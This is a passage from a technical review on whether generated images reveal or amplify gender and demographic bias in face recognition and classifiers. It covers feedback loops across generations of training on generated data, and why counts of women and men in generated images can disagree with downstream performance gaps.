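In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) tested eight face recognition systems on generated faces, including a commercial system that forensic laboratories use. He generated images of 4,991 fictional people, balanced by gender, age and 18 ancestry groups, in passport photos, everyday scenes, security-camera stills and simulated video. Results hardly differed between groups on passport photos, but they differed widely between ancestry groups on stills and video. A test on passport photos alone would have missed these differences.

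He then checked the results on real faces. The table shows women's false accept rate divided by men's when each system used one threshold for everyone.

| Test faces | Systems | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, video | Commercial | 1.4 |
| Real, FairFace | Commercial | 2.5 |
| Real, FairFace | Seven open-source | 1.5–1.8 |
| Real, FairFace at security-camera quality | Seven open-source | 1.4–1.7 |
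| Real, BFW | Six open-source | 1.7–2.7 |

All the ratios are above 1, so with both generated and real faces, the systems mistake two different women for the same person more often than two different men. The size of the ratio differs, though. For the commercial system, it was much smaller on generated faces, but these were simulated video while the real faces were photographs, so image quality may explain part of the difference.

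The generator can also change the size of the gap by making the people in one group look too alike. Even a good verifier will then accept more pairs of different people from that group as matches. Geradts had to remove 70% of the West African faces from one generator as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. When he repeated part of the test with FLUX.2, a different generator, the systems still overstated or understated the evidence for a match by different amounts for different ancestry groups, but these differences were about half as large. He concludes that generated faces reliably show the direction of a bias but not its size.

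Geradts also considers generated faces suitable for testing remedies, though his results support this better for ancestry than for gender. One remedy adjusts each similarity score according to how closely the face resembles the most similar faces in a fixed comparison set. It did not reduce the difference between women and men on generated video. On FairFace images at security-camera quality, it lowered the ratio from 1.4–1.7 to 1.1–1.3, and on BFW it raised the ratio slightly. A developer who tested the remedy only on generated faces would have missed the improvement on FairFace.

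### Training and testing on the same generator

All the models in these audits had learned from real images. If a model learns from generated images and is tested on more images from the same generator, its performance will usually look too good. Suppose a generator nearly always places women engineers beside a window. A classifier trained on its images can learn to use the window as a cue, which will help it on new images from the same generator but not on real photographs. If the generator's images of men have no similar pattern, testing on generated images will miss a gap between women and men that testing on real photographs would reveal.

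van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, measured this overstatement, mainly on tables of data rather than images. They trained generators on two artificial problems and three collections of census or medical records. For each, they split one generator's output into a training set and a test set and trained a neural network on the first. Its average score was 0.841 on the generated test set but 0.738 on real data. The overstatement was not universal: the two scores were almost identical for the census records, and the generated score was too low for one medical dataset (0.832 against 0.912).

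The difference can be far larger for images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen-Image pictures, and it recognised nearly all new Qwen-Image pictures but few real ones.

Testing on data from other generators reduces the problem, because different generators are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. When van Breugel and colleagues trained 20 generators on the same real data from different random starting points, and tested each network on data from generators it had not learned from, the average score was 0.724, slightly too low but much closer to the real result. Mistakes that all the generators share would still go unnoticed.

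Generators are expected to be least accurate for groups with few examples. In one medical dataset, networks trained on a single generator's data did worse than a network trained on real data for most minority groups, even though overall performance was similar. A test set from the same generator may therefore overstate performance most for the group the researcher is worried about.

### What to check before using the gap

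Whether the aim is to judge the generator or the tested model, the researcher needs the model's gap on comparable real images:

contribution of the generated images = gap on generated images − gap on real images

Suppose a classifier has a gap of 9 points on generated images and 6 on real photographs. The 3-point difference is the result for someone judging the generator, but measurement error for someone judging the classifier.

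To judge the generator, a researcher should compare the generated images with real photographs that match them in task, setting and difficulty. The researcher should also check the labels for each gender and repeat the test with several classifiers, as when a model is trained on generated images. A small difference still doesn't show that the generator draws women and men equally well, because GAN-test doesn't detect a lack of variety. Detecting that requires training a model on the images too.

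A gap can be used to judge the tested model only if the generated images contribute little to it. Geradts recommends always including a set of real faces and a second generator. The real images should be absent from the generator's training data, and the tested model should not have been trained on the generator's output.

*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a generated test set should disagree with real test sets no more than the real sets disagree with each other. The study ran 24 face recognition models on 12 generated sets and seven real ones. The best two generated sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, ranked the models much as the real sets did, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 over four error measures. For ControlFace10k, the correlation was −0.52, so it tended to reverse the ranking. The earlier review by Borsukiewicz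 and colleagues notes that ControlFace10k is presented as addressing demographic bias but does not keep its invented people distinct enough.

These correlations are for overall performance. A test set that ranks models correctly by accuracy could still rank them wrongly by gender gap, so a researcher would need to compute the same correlation for the gaps to check. Seven of the 24 models had also been trained on generated faces, some on Vec2Face's, which may have distorted part of the ranking.

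Validating a generator requires real images of the groups being tested, and these are scarce for rare groups. Accuracy on common groups may not carry over to rare ones. In the CompDiff study, FairDiffusion's average error was 0.016 in the nine mid-sized groups and 0.030 in the nine rarest. A comparison of only women and men seldom has this problem, because both groups are usually large. Generated test images are also less useful for that comparison, since real images gave better estimates for the most common groups in the same study. They are more useful for small combinations of age, sex and race, or for conditions such as poor security video, where real images of known people are hard to get.

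## Does the gap grow over several generations of training on generated images?

Every experiment described so far covered one round, in which a generator learned from real images and its output trained or tested a downstream model. If people post generated images online, later generators will learn from them too. Researchers simulate this loop by adding a generator's images to the training data, training a new generator and a new downstream model on the mix, measuring the gap on real photographs, and repeating. They call each repetition a generation. The replacement experiment by Chen and colleagues used the same generator throughout, so even its 100% condition is a single round.

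### Why one round is a poor guide

Small changes in the gap compound over generations. If the gap starts at 3 points and each generation multiplies it by 1.1, it reaches 7.8 points after ten generations. If the factor is 0.9, it shrinks to about 1 point. After one generation, the gaps in the two cases are 3.3 and 2.7 points, a difference far too small to detect with the 1,000 photographs of each gender in the earlier worked example.

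The factor need not stay constant either. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that accumulate when generators are trained on other generators' images: finite samples, models that cannot fully represent the data, and flaws in the training procedure. Finite samples are a particular problem for small groups. If 1% of a generator's welder images show women, and the next generator is trained on 100 of its welder images, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 shows a woman. Neither the new generator nor any later one will then have women welders to learn from, unless real images of women welders are added to the training data.

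### When only the labels are recycled

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies a simpler loop with no image generator. People post photographs online, and some let a model write the tags. In each round, m new images arrive with human labels and k with the current model's labels. The next model trains on these images and all the earlier data.

They track a bias statistic, such as the share of people the model labels as women. Amplification is how far the statistic under the model's labels is from the statistic under human labels, averaged over the same kind of images.

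Their example is a set of photographs of women in healthcare who could be doctors or nurses, and nothing in the pictures shows which. Two thirds are labelled "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will label every new picture "nurse". If half of the next dataset comes from this model, the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67% to 83%, which makes "nurse" an even safer guess next time. A model that samples its labels, choosing "nurse" at random two thirds of the time, makes more mistakes on individual pictures but keeps the share at 67%.

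Image generators do sample, but their settings can push them towards typical images. For example, a high guidance weight makes images less varied, so it could have somewhat the same effect as choosing the most likely label. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) examines how such settings change bias, including the gender of the lawyers that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates, but only over a single round.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if the model's statistic stays within δ of its training data's, however the images are labelled. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, they prove that in every round

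amplification ≤ ((m + k) ÷ m) × δ

Suppose the dataset's statistic has drifted by b. Newly trained models then drift by at most b + δ. They supply a fraction k ÷ (m + k) of the new labels, and the remaining labels, from humans, have no drift. In the long run, the dataset settles where b = (k ÷ (m + k)) × (b + δ), which gives b = (k ÷ m) × δ. Adding the model's own δ gives the bound. The total can reach five times δ if models supply 80% of new labels, and twice δ if they supply 50%.

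Taori and Hashimoto's first image experiment used CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small synthetic pictures, adjusted so that half showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when 50% did. Accuracy improved because the dataset kept growing. Although the classifier always gave its most likely label, it behaved much like one that picks labels at random according to their predicted probabilities. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with an earlier conjecture that classifiers that perfectly fit their training data also reproduce its label proportions, even among images they cannot tell apart.

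Gender predictions were less stable. In imSitu, a collection of photographs of people doing things, the true share of women is 70% in activities that mostly show women, but the first model predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50% model labels. The bound did not usefully limit this drift, because δ was about 20 points and even twice that puts the limit above 100%. In activities that mostly show men, predictions drifted the other way, to below 10% women, compared with a true share of 31%.

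Most of the distortion in the activities that mostly show women therefore came from the first training, which added 20 points, while the loop added 5 to 7 of the 10 points that remained. Even so, if the shares describe the same photographs, a model that labels 97% of people as women can correctly label at most 3 of every 30 men, down from at most 10 in the first round. In the activities that mostly show men, the model mislabels women instead. The accuracy gap averaged over all activities could therefore stay near zero while both problems got worse.

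Their text experiment gives the clearest comparison between sampling and choosing the most likely output. They trained the small language model GPT-2 on its own completions and counted quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text. The average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most likely text.

### When the images are recycled too

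In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a series of image generators and classifiers. The generators were variational autoencoders, an older type that learns to compress images and rebuild them. In the main experiment, the researchers trained each new generator only on images from the previous one. They then trained a classifier on the new generator's images, using labels from the previous classifier, and tested it on real images.

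| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Groups | Images useless for training by generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST (handwritten digits) | Below 5, or 5 and above | Red, green | 15 |
| ColoredSVHN (house numbers) | Below 5, or 5 and above | Red, green | 5 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | "Attractive" or not | Women, men | 1–5 |
| FairFace (faces) | Man or woman | Seven races, two age bands | 1–5 |

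Besides the accuracy difference between groups, they measured the demographic parity difference and the equalized odds difference. The demographic parity difference is the gap in how often each group gets the positive answer. To get the equalized odds difference, they compared the groups' true-positive rates, then their false-positive rates, and kept whichever gap was wider.

In another version of the experiment, the images always came from the first generator and only the labels passed from one generation to the next. On ColoredSVHN, demographic parity and equalized odds differences both grew by roughly 0.2 over 40 generations, on a scale from 0 to 1. On FairFace, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten generations, and the accuracy difference between groups rose by 0.1.

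A developer who checks each model only against the previous one could easily miss such a decline. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each ColoredMNIST classifier against its predecessor's labels instead of the true ones, the equalized odds difference stayed below 0.06 on average in every generation. The difference grew to more than 0.2 when they used the original test set.

When the generators were chained as well, men went from 42% of the original CelebA photographs to eventually 0% of the generated images. The paper reports this as the erasure of the "minoritized" group, a label chosen after seeing which way the images drifted. For FairFace, it reports in one place that women's share rose, even though women were the smaller group at 47%, and elsewhere that the balance was maintained.

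So the larger group does not always take over. The generated digits converged on a blur resembling an 8 on ColoredMNIST and a 3 on ColoredSVHN. Faces may converge on a blur too, and the dominant gender would then be whichever one the labelling classifier assigns to that blur. This is a guess, but it would explain why CelebA also drifted towards "unattractive" even though 51% of the real photographs were labelled "attractive".

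The CelebA results are weak evidence about the downstream gap, because the classifiers were close to chance from the start. On ColoredMNIST, when a fixed classifier trained on real images supplied the labels, the downstream classifiers eventually collapsed to giving every image the same answer, which reduced the equalized odds difference to zero. Classifiers trained on labels from their predecessors stayed 10 to 20 points more accurate but were much less fair.

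Wyllie and colleagues tried to counter the drift with a sampling method called STAR. For a training batch of 256 images on ColoredMNIST, STAR draws a pool of 320, sorts them by predicted label and group, and tries to take 64 from each of the four combinations. Random images fill the rest of the batch if a combination runs short. STAR reduced the demographic parity difference on both digit datasets and on CelebA when applied to the classifiers in the labels-only chain. But on ColoredMNIST, the equalized odds and accuracy differences began to rise after generation 15, because equal quotas conflict with the original labels.

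When the generators were chained, applying STAR to them preserved the balance of groups better than applying it to the classifiers. It still could not keep CelebA balanced, because STAR selected each batch from a pool only 25% larger, which could not supply men once the generator stopped producing them. On FairFace, STAR failed because the classifier that sorted faces by race was about 80% accurate for White faces and 45% for the others, which made the quotas unreliable.

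### Real images in every round

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, kept all the original images and added generated ones from a queue that held at most three generations. They also filtered out poor images. They ran ten generations with GANs on Colorized MNIST and CIFAR-20/100, and four with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hard ImageNet, whose objects usually appear against backgrounds that help identify them. None of these datasets has a separate gender label. The subgroups are colours in Colorized MNIST and narrow categories within broader ones in CIFAR-20/100. On Hard ImageNet, they measured reliance on the background instead.

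Bias did not grow consistently. On Colorized MNIST, most measures improved slightly, but accuracy on the worst subgroups depended on the network. When colours were spread evenly at the start, this accuracy rose over the generations for VGG-19, a large network, and fell for AlexNet, a smaller one. When colours were spread unevenly, it fell substantially for VGG-19 and rose for AlexNet.

On CIFAR-20/100, the largest disparity between subgroups shrank for every network trained from scratch. Some of that reduction may only reflect worse classification overall, since the smallest network lost up to 20% of its accuracy. The generated images were also very poor, with an FID above 200 in every generation. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did worse over the generations, and more of them declined in both accuracy and fairness. On Hard ImageNet, all the networks came to rely less on the background, even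 where accuracy fell.

Zhang and colleagues propose a formula for these mixed results:

next bias = (1 − γ) × (1 + δ_D + δ_Q × (1 − q) + δ_U × u) × current bias

Here γ is the network's capacity to resist bias, q is the quality of the generated images, and u is how unevenly the generator covers the data. The constants δ_D, δ_Q and δ_U set how much the dataset's own bias, poor quality and uneven coverage matter. Bias grows if the product of the two brackets is above 1. The researchers call the formula a conjecture and don't estimate the constants. Under the formula, a model with no bias could never acquire any, but Wyllie and colleagues report unfairness emerging from datasets that were unbiased at the start.

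### Do the designs explain the disagreement?

| Study | What the loop reuses | Real data | Labels on reused data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and Hashimoto | Labels only | All original images and labels, plus new ones | Previous classifier's likeliest label |
| Wyllie and colleagues | Images and labels | None in the main experiment | Previous classifier |
| Zhang and colleagues | Images | All original images | Category requested from the generator |

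The share of real data probably explains why the decline was so steep for Wyllie and colleagues. When they varied the share of generated images on ColoredMNIST from 0% to 90%, higher shares generally gave lower accuracy and larger differences between groups. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes theoretical work that supports this, in which generators can avoid collapse if each round keeps all the earlier data or if generated images make up only a small part of the training set.

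Real data alone did not prevent skewed gender predictions on imSitu, though. Taori and Hashimoto never discarded a human label, and even in the 80% condition only about half of the final training set had model labels. Predictions still came close to 100% women, because the first model's predictions already differed greatly from its training data.

Wyllie and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling even with 0% generated images, because each classifier was still trained on labels predicted by the previous one. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the requested category as the label, which may be one reason they saw no general amplification. Sampling matters in the GPT-2 experiment, but it can't explain why results were stable on CIFAR-5m but not on imSitu, because both classifiers always chose the most likely label. Neither study with image generators compared different sampling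 settings.

These differences in design don't explain why VGG-19 and AlexNet gave different results, since both went through the same loop. Each result averages only three runs, so some of the difference could be chance. A cleaner test would use the same generator and network in four chains, one for each combination of real images (included or not) and labels (requested or recycled), and report accuracy for women and men in each generation.

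### Newer loops

Nobody appears to have run that test with a generator from 2025 or 2026. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned a text-to-image diffusion model on its own output. Colours became more saturated from the first generation, and more than when the model trained only on images from the original pretrained model. The study also measured the shift in gender balance, using 100 images for each of ten occupations, but this measures representation, not a gap in downstream performance.

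*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) compares two ways of training models repeatedly on generated text, using gender-labelled biographies from 28 professions. In one, each generation is a fresh copy of the base model, trained on biographies that the previous model generated. In the other, a single model keeps training on its own output. A comparison model trains only on biographies that people wrote.

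Drift can even occur without retraining. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, started with a prompt such as "a person feeling happy", generated an image, had another model describe it in 50 to 60 words, and used the description as the next prompt. They repeated this until successive descriptions were nearly the same. The people in the images became younger, and the images of emotions showed women more often. The researchers also found that some predictions relied on the background or the person's hair instead of the face or body. A model that relies on such cues could become better or worse at recognising an activity or emotion as the people in the images change.

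## Why can the downstream gap disagree with a count of women and men?

Training on equal numbers of images of women and men has not reliably made models perform equally well on both, and using a generator that produces mostly images of men has not always widened the performance gap. Some of these disagreements may come from the counts, which depend on the prompts and on the software that labels the images.

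### What direct counts find

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest counts. The researchers wrote 3,217 prompts that don't specify gender, covering 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. Five open generators, two from the Flux family and three versions of Stable Diffusion, each produced 200 images per prompt. One model located the people in each image, and another labelled each cropped figure female, male or unclear. The researchers then grouped similar prompts into clusters. The table gives the share of images showing women in some of the most lopsided clusters.

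| Kind of prompt | Cluster with many women | Cluster with few women |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care, 88% | Football, 2% |
| Places | Schools, 68% | Car-related places, 7% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear, 83% | Metal objects, 21% |
| Occupations | Nursing, 96% | Installers, about 0% |

The generators drew more men than women overall, but the skew varied with the kind of prompt. Prompts naming occupations mostly produced almost only men, while the share of women for prompts naming objects clustered around 40%. Girrbach and colleagues note that earlier research, which mostly used occupations, had therefore studied an extreme case. A count based on occupations probably exaggerates the skew of a training set generated from ordinary web captions, which also mention dogs, beaches and kitchens.

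The count also leaves out images that a downstream model would train on. Girrbach and colleagues discarded images with no person of clear gender and images that showed both women and men, and they dropped any prompt with fewer than 100 usable images. They kept 2,293,295 of 3,217,000 images, or 71%. A retrieval model trained on the full set would train on many group scenes that the count doesn't cover.

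Studies that count women and men in generated images reach different conclusions about whether newer generators are fairer. *BiasIG* (2026), a comparison of eight generators, concludes that recent advances have reduced gender bias, though not racial bias. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found no steady improvement across versions of Stable Diffusion. The share of women in their images was on average 20 to 46 percentage points below women's share of the US workforce, and in the newer versions it changed more with the wording of the prompt. The two studies used different prompts and sets of generators, so both conclusions may be correct for the images they cover.

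### How much of the skew does the generator add?

Seshadri and colleagues compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the images it had learned from. For each occupation they computed

amplification = |women's share of generated images − 50| − |women's share of training images − 50|

with shares in percent. A positive result means the generated images are further from an equal split than the training images. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points when they chose training images simply by looking for the occupation in the caption. It shrank as they made the captions and prompts more alike.

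| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those that name no gender | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Worded like the prompts and naming no gender | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

The main reason is that people mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions named the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Women appeared in 25% of all training images of engineers, in 40% of those whose captions named a gender, and in 10% of the rest. When the prompt named no gender, 10% of Stable Diffusion's images of engineers showed women, the same share as in training images whose captions named no gender. Smith and colleagues nevertheless use the drop from 25% to 10% as an example of amplification, a comparison that Seshadri and colleagues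 warn against.

A skewed count can go with an excess gap near zero partly because the real photographs in the baseline may have much the same skew, so there is little amplification. The bias can still be large, since nine engineers in ten are still men.

### How wrong can the count be?

Even an accurate gender classifier can miscount. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) paid people to label about 9,000 faces generated by StyleGAN2, a GAN, and 64.2% were women. With a classifier that correctly labelled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, the estimated share was 61.0%, a relative error of 4.98%. With a weaker classifier, whose average accuracy was about 86%, the estimate was 53.2%. A researcher who relied on the weaker classifier would think the images were nearly balanced and might be puzzled by a downstream gap that the true proportions could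 explain.

The errors don't cancel because the classifier mistakes more women for men than men for women. If the researcher knows both error rates, a simple correction is possible:

true share of women = (measured share − w) ÷ (c − w)

Here c is the fraction of women the classifier labels correctly, and w is the fraction of men it labels as women. With the better classifier, the correction gives (0.610 − 0.017) ÷ (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638, which is 0.62% from the true value. Teo and colleagues measured c and w on real faces, so the correction assumes that the classifier makes similar errors on generated ones, which their checks supported.

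Text-to-image generators add another problem, because some of their images show no face, several people or somebody's back. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, labelled 6,000 images from three generators by hand and found that about 12% had no single person of clear gender. They then ran seven automatic detectors on the same images. Their bias score for a generator is the average over prompts of

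|men − women| ÷ (men + women)

which is 0 if every prompt gives equal numbers and 1 if every prompt gives only one gender. The last column shows each detector's largest error in this score for any of the generators.

| Detector | Clear images kept | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Largest error in bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 97.5% | 90.2% | −8.8% |
| CLIP, confident labels only | 19.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% | +27.0% |
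| CLIP with an "uncertain" option | 66.2% | 96.5% | 37.4% | +13.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 98.8% | 88.3% | +5.9% |
| Face++ | 97.9% | 98.1% | 77.1% | −5.9% |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 98.8% | 81.4% | −2.9% |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 98.7% | 88.3% | −5.6% |

The detector with the most accurate labels made the largest error. It overestimated one generator's bias by 26.95%, which moved that generator from least biased of the three to second most biased. The detector uses Seshadri and colleagues' 90% confidence cutoff, which discarded four fifths of the clear images.

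Small samples may explain part of this overestimate. Lyu and colleagues generated 20 images per prompt, so the detector kept only three or four. A prompt that produces women and men equally often would score 0.18 on average with 20 images and 0.38 with four, because small samples are rarely split evenly. Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 images for each prompt and occupation, so the effect would be much smaller in their results.

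All seven detectors labelled men more accurately than women, which tends to make women look rarer than they are, but these errors are too small to explain most disagreements. The human annotators labelled 64% of the images as men and 24% as women, and a detector that misses one woman in ten would not make that look balanced. The wording of the prompt can matter far more. Teo and colleagues found women in 18.6% of Stable Diffusion's images for "A photo with the face of an individual" and in 54.8% for "A photo with the face of a person".

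### An invented example

A perfect count could still disagree with the downstream gap. Suppose a classifier's error rate for each gender depends on two things:

error = fidelity penalty + 4 ÷ √(number of training images of that gender)

The fidelity penalty is the error caused by unrealistic or badly matched images. The other term shrinks as the number of images grows and is 0.04 (4%) for 10,000 images. All the numbers below are invented, and the gaps are computed before rounding.

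| Images of men | Images of women | Fidelity penalty | Error, men | Error, women | Downstream gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2,000 | None | 4.5% | 8.9% | 4.5 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 6 points for women | 5.7% | 11.7% | 6.0 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 4.5 points for men | 9.0% | 8.9% | About 0 |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | None | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 4.5 points for men | 5.9% | 2.8% | −3.1 |

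The balanced training set has the largest gap. The other four sets contain 80% men, but their gaps range from 4.5 points in men's favour to 3.1 points in women's favour.

The last two rows show why the share of women is a poor predictor of the gap even when fidelity is equal. The classifier's error depends on the number of images of women, but researchers usually report the count as a fraction. Ten times as many images, in the same proportions, cut the gap from 4.5 points to 1.4. The fidelity penalty does not shrink, so it matters more as the training set grows. A researcher could tell the two causes apart by training on sets of different sizes and checking whether the gap shrinks.

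Lack of variety, unlike a fixed penalty, reduces the effective number of training images. If the 2,000 images of women in the first row were near-copies of 500, the classifier would learn about as much as it would from 500 images, and its error for women would be 17.9% instead of 8.9%. Adding more images would lower this error only if they added variety.

The classifier in the example learns about women only from images of women, but real classifiers usually learn something about women from images of men too. *Representation Matters* (2021) allowed for this by fitting real data with a curve in which a group's error depends on both its own number of examples and the total. The curve could follow the main trends, but some of its estimated constants were very uncertain, so we shouldn't expect to predict a gender gap precisely from the numbers of women and men.

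### What breaks the link between numbers and performance?

**Unequal fidelity** is the penalty in the invented example. Chakraborty and colleagues found that generators tend to show men at work and women posing, which is a plausible source of the penalty. Correcting the numbers of women and men would not help, and neither did Fair Diffusion, an existing debiasing method. In the examples they show, it left the woman posing or idle in every pair, even when they told it which features to correct.

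The privacy experiment by Archbold and colleagues provides evidence that the size of a group does not fully explain how much a classifier's performance drops for that group. For each label, such as "smiling" or an age band, they measured how much a classifier's AUC fell when its training images came from a generator with differential privacy, where a smaller ε means stricter privacy. They correlated this drop with how common the label was, so a negative correlation means that AUC fell more for rarer labels.

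| Dataset | ε | Average AUC without privacy | Average AUC with privacy | Correlation between frequency and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10 | 0.891 | 0.789 | −0.08 |
| CelebA | 1 | 0.891 | 0.548 | −0.11 |
| FairFace | 10 | 0.872 | 0.595 | −0.73 |
| FairFace | 1 | 0.872 | 0.514 | 0.02 |

Rarity predicted the loss in only one of the four cases. The two results at ε = 1 are weak evidence, though, because the classifier's AUC fell close to 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, so the size of the loss mostly reflects how good the classifier was to begin with. CelebA at ε = 10 is better evidence, since the classifier still worked fairly well and the loss had almost no relation to frequency.

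Recognition of "Smiling" got much worse there, although it is a common label. Archbold and colleagues suggest that recognition falls more for labels that depend on a small part of the face, because less information remains after noise is added for privacy. They didn't test this. Because these are losses in recognising labels, they support the general point about group size more than any claim about gender.

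**Gender tied to context.** A classifier trained on equal numbers of women and men can still learn to rely on something that differs between them. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) balanced real photographs so that each label appeared equally often with each gender. The trained models still exaggerated the links between labels and gender, as much as models trained on unbalanced data.

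Generated images can hide such a link completely. van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, give an example with four yes-or-no variables connected like this:

A → B → Y ← C

Suppose a sensitive trait A, such as gender, influences B, and B and C influence Y, the outcome to predict. Someone copies the real data but replaces A with random values. A is then unrelated to the other variables in the copy, so the data look fair. A model trained on the copy learns that B predicts Y, and its predictions on the copy also look unrelated to A. But in the real world A still influences B, so the model's predictions differ by group when someone uses it on real data.

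In the occupation example, A could be gender, B a hard hat and Y the label "engineer". Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of women and men and puts a hard hat on 90% of the engineers of each gender. Neither a count of people nor a count of hats by gender would show bias. But if 80% of male engineers and only 40% of female engineers wear hard hats in real photographs, a classifier that relied entirely on the hat would recognise them at those same rates, a true-positive-rate gap of 40 points. The example in *Beyond Privacy* is about group differences in predictions, not in accuracy, but the same reasoning applies.

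van Breugel and van der Schaar note that a generator can be designed to avoid this, but only if its designer knows where people will use the downstream model. The flaw lies in the difference between the generated images and the real ones, so no measurement of the generated images alone can find it.

The gap can also be zero despite unequal counts if the task doesn't depend on gender. A classifier that detects whether a photograph was taken indoors can learn as much from pictures of men as from pictures of women. In the invented example, it would learn from all 10,000 images and have an error of 4% for both genders, even with 8,000 men and 2,000 women. A gap of zero on such a task would not mean that the generator treats women and men alike.

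Wang and Russakovsky's experiments suggest that a model finetuned on only a few images may keep the gap it learned in pretraining, whichever gender appears more often in the new images.

**Prompts that fix gender.** Counts normally use gender-neutral prompts, but training images are often generated from captions that name a gender. In Seshadri and colleagues' data, 59.5% of captions named a gender, and images generated from those captions matched the gender in the original images 98.41% of the time. For engineers, a neutral prompt produced 10% women, but a training set generated from all the engineer captions should contain roughly 25%, because many of those captions specify a woman. The count and the downstream gap would then reflect different sets of images from the same generator.

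### A parallel from word embeddings

Researchers who study language models have tested directly whether a measure of bias inside a model predicts bias in its use. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings are close together. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures whether, say, career words are closer to male words than family words are:

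association of a word = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

WEAT score = sum of associations for career words − sum of associations for family words

Researchers usually divide the result by a standard deviation to make scores comparable.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, made embeddings more and less biased, either by changing the training text or by moving words within the finished embedding. They used each embedding in a system that detects hate speech or one that identifies whom a pronoun refers to, and measured the system's performance gap. Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, they found no reliable correlation between WEAT and the gap. The clearest relationship, a moderate positive one, appeared in the pronoun task with one method of making embeddings,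 word2vec, but not with another, fastText. Some other combinations gave negative correlations.

The choice of embedding method could even reverse the gap. With unadjusted fastText embeddings, the English hate speech detector's precision (the share of flagged posts that were hateful) was 10 points higher for posts about men than for posts about women. With unadjusted word2vec embeddings, it was 4 points lower.

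In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the two measures had often covered different biases. For example, one version of WEAT compared mathematics with the arts, while the pronoun task was about jobs. When they repeated the analysis with WEAT words taken from each task's own test data, they found moderate to high correlations with some performance measures but little or none with others. Mismatched measures therefore explain only part of the earlier result.

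The same objection applies to images. A count of men and women among engineers has no obvious connection with a gap in smile detection, so a disagreement between them would not be surprising. A fair comparison would count women and men in the images that the downstream model trains on, separately for each label it learns. The parallel with WEAT is imperfect, though, because WEAT measures a finished part of the system, while a count measures its training data.

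Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, studied CLIP image-text models and found that more internal bias often went with better downstream performance, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. They measured overall performance rather than the difference between women and men, but their result suggests that choosing the most accurate model does not protect against bias.

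Nobody appears to have run the equivalent of the word embedding experiment with image generators. Researchers could adjust one generator in perhaps 20 steps to produce images of women more or less often, then train a separate downstream model on the images from each step. Plotting the downstream gap against the share of women in the images would show how closely the two are related for that generator and task.

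### How the image studies compare

Without such an experiment, the evidence consists of separate cases. The table sorts the main ones by whether the count of women and men agrees with the downstream result.

| Pattern | Study | Women and men in the images | Downstream result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed count, no wider gap | Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion favours men for most neutral prompts | Retrieval gap on CC3M fell from 1.2 points to 0 | Nobody counted these images, and captions fixed many genders |
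| Balanced count, gap | Huber and colleagues, SynFace | 50.2% women | 2.56 points, against 1.93 with real faces | Excess gap within measurement error |
| Balanced count, gap | Kotti and colleagues | About half women, from Huber and colleagues' count of the same generator | 3.2 points, against 5.7 with real faces | Count and gap come from different samples |
| Balanced count, gap | Basu and colleagues, UTKFace | Equal numbers in each group | Worst-group accuracy 57.9% or 76.0%, depending on variety | Not a direct comparison of women and men |
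| Agreement | Qraitem and colleagues | Changed from skewed to equal within labels | Worst-group accuracy rose by 12.7 points | Not a direct comparison of women and men |
| Agreement | Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues | Balanced by gender and ethnicity | No significant difference between women and men | A small difference could have gone undetected |
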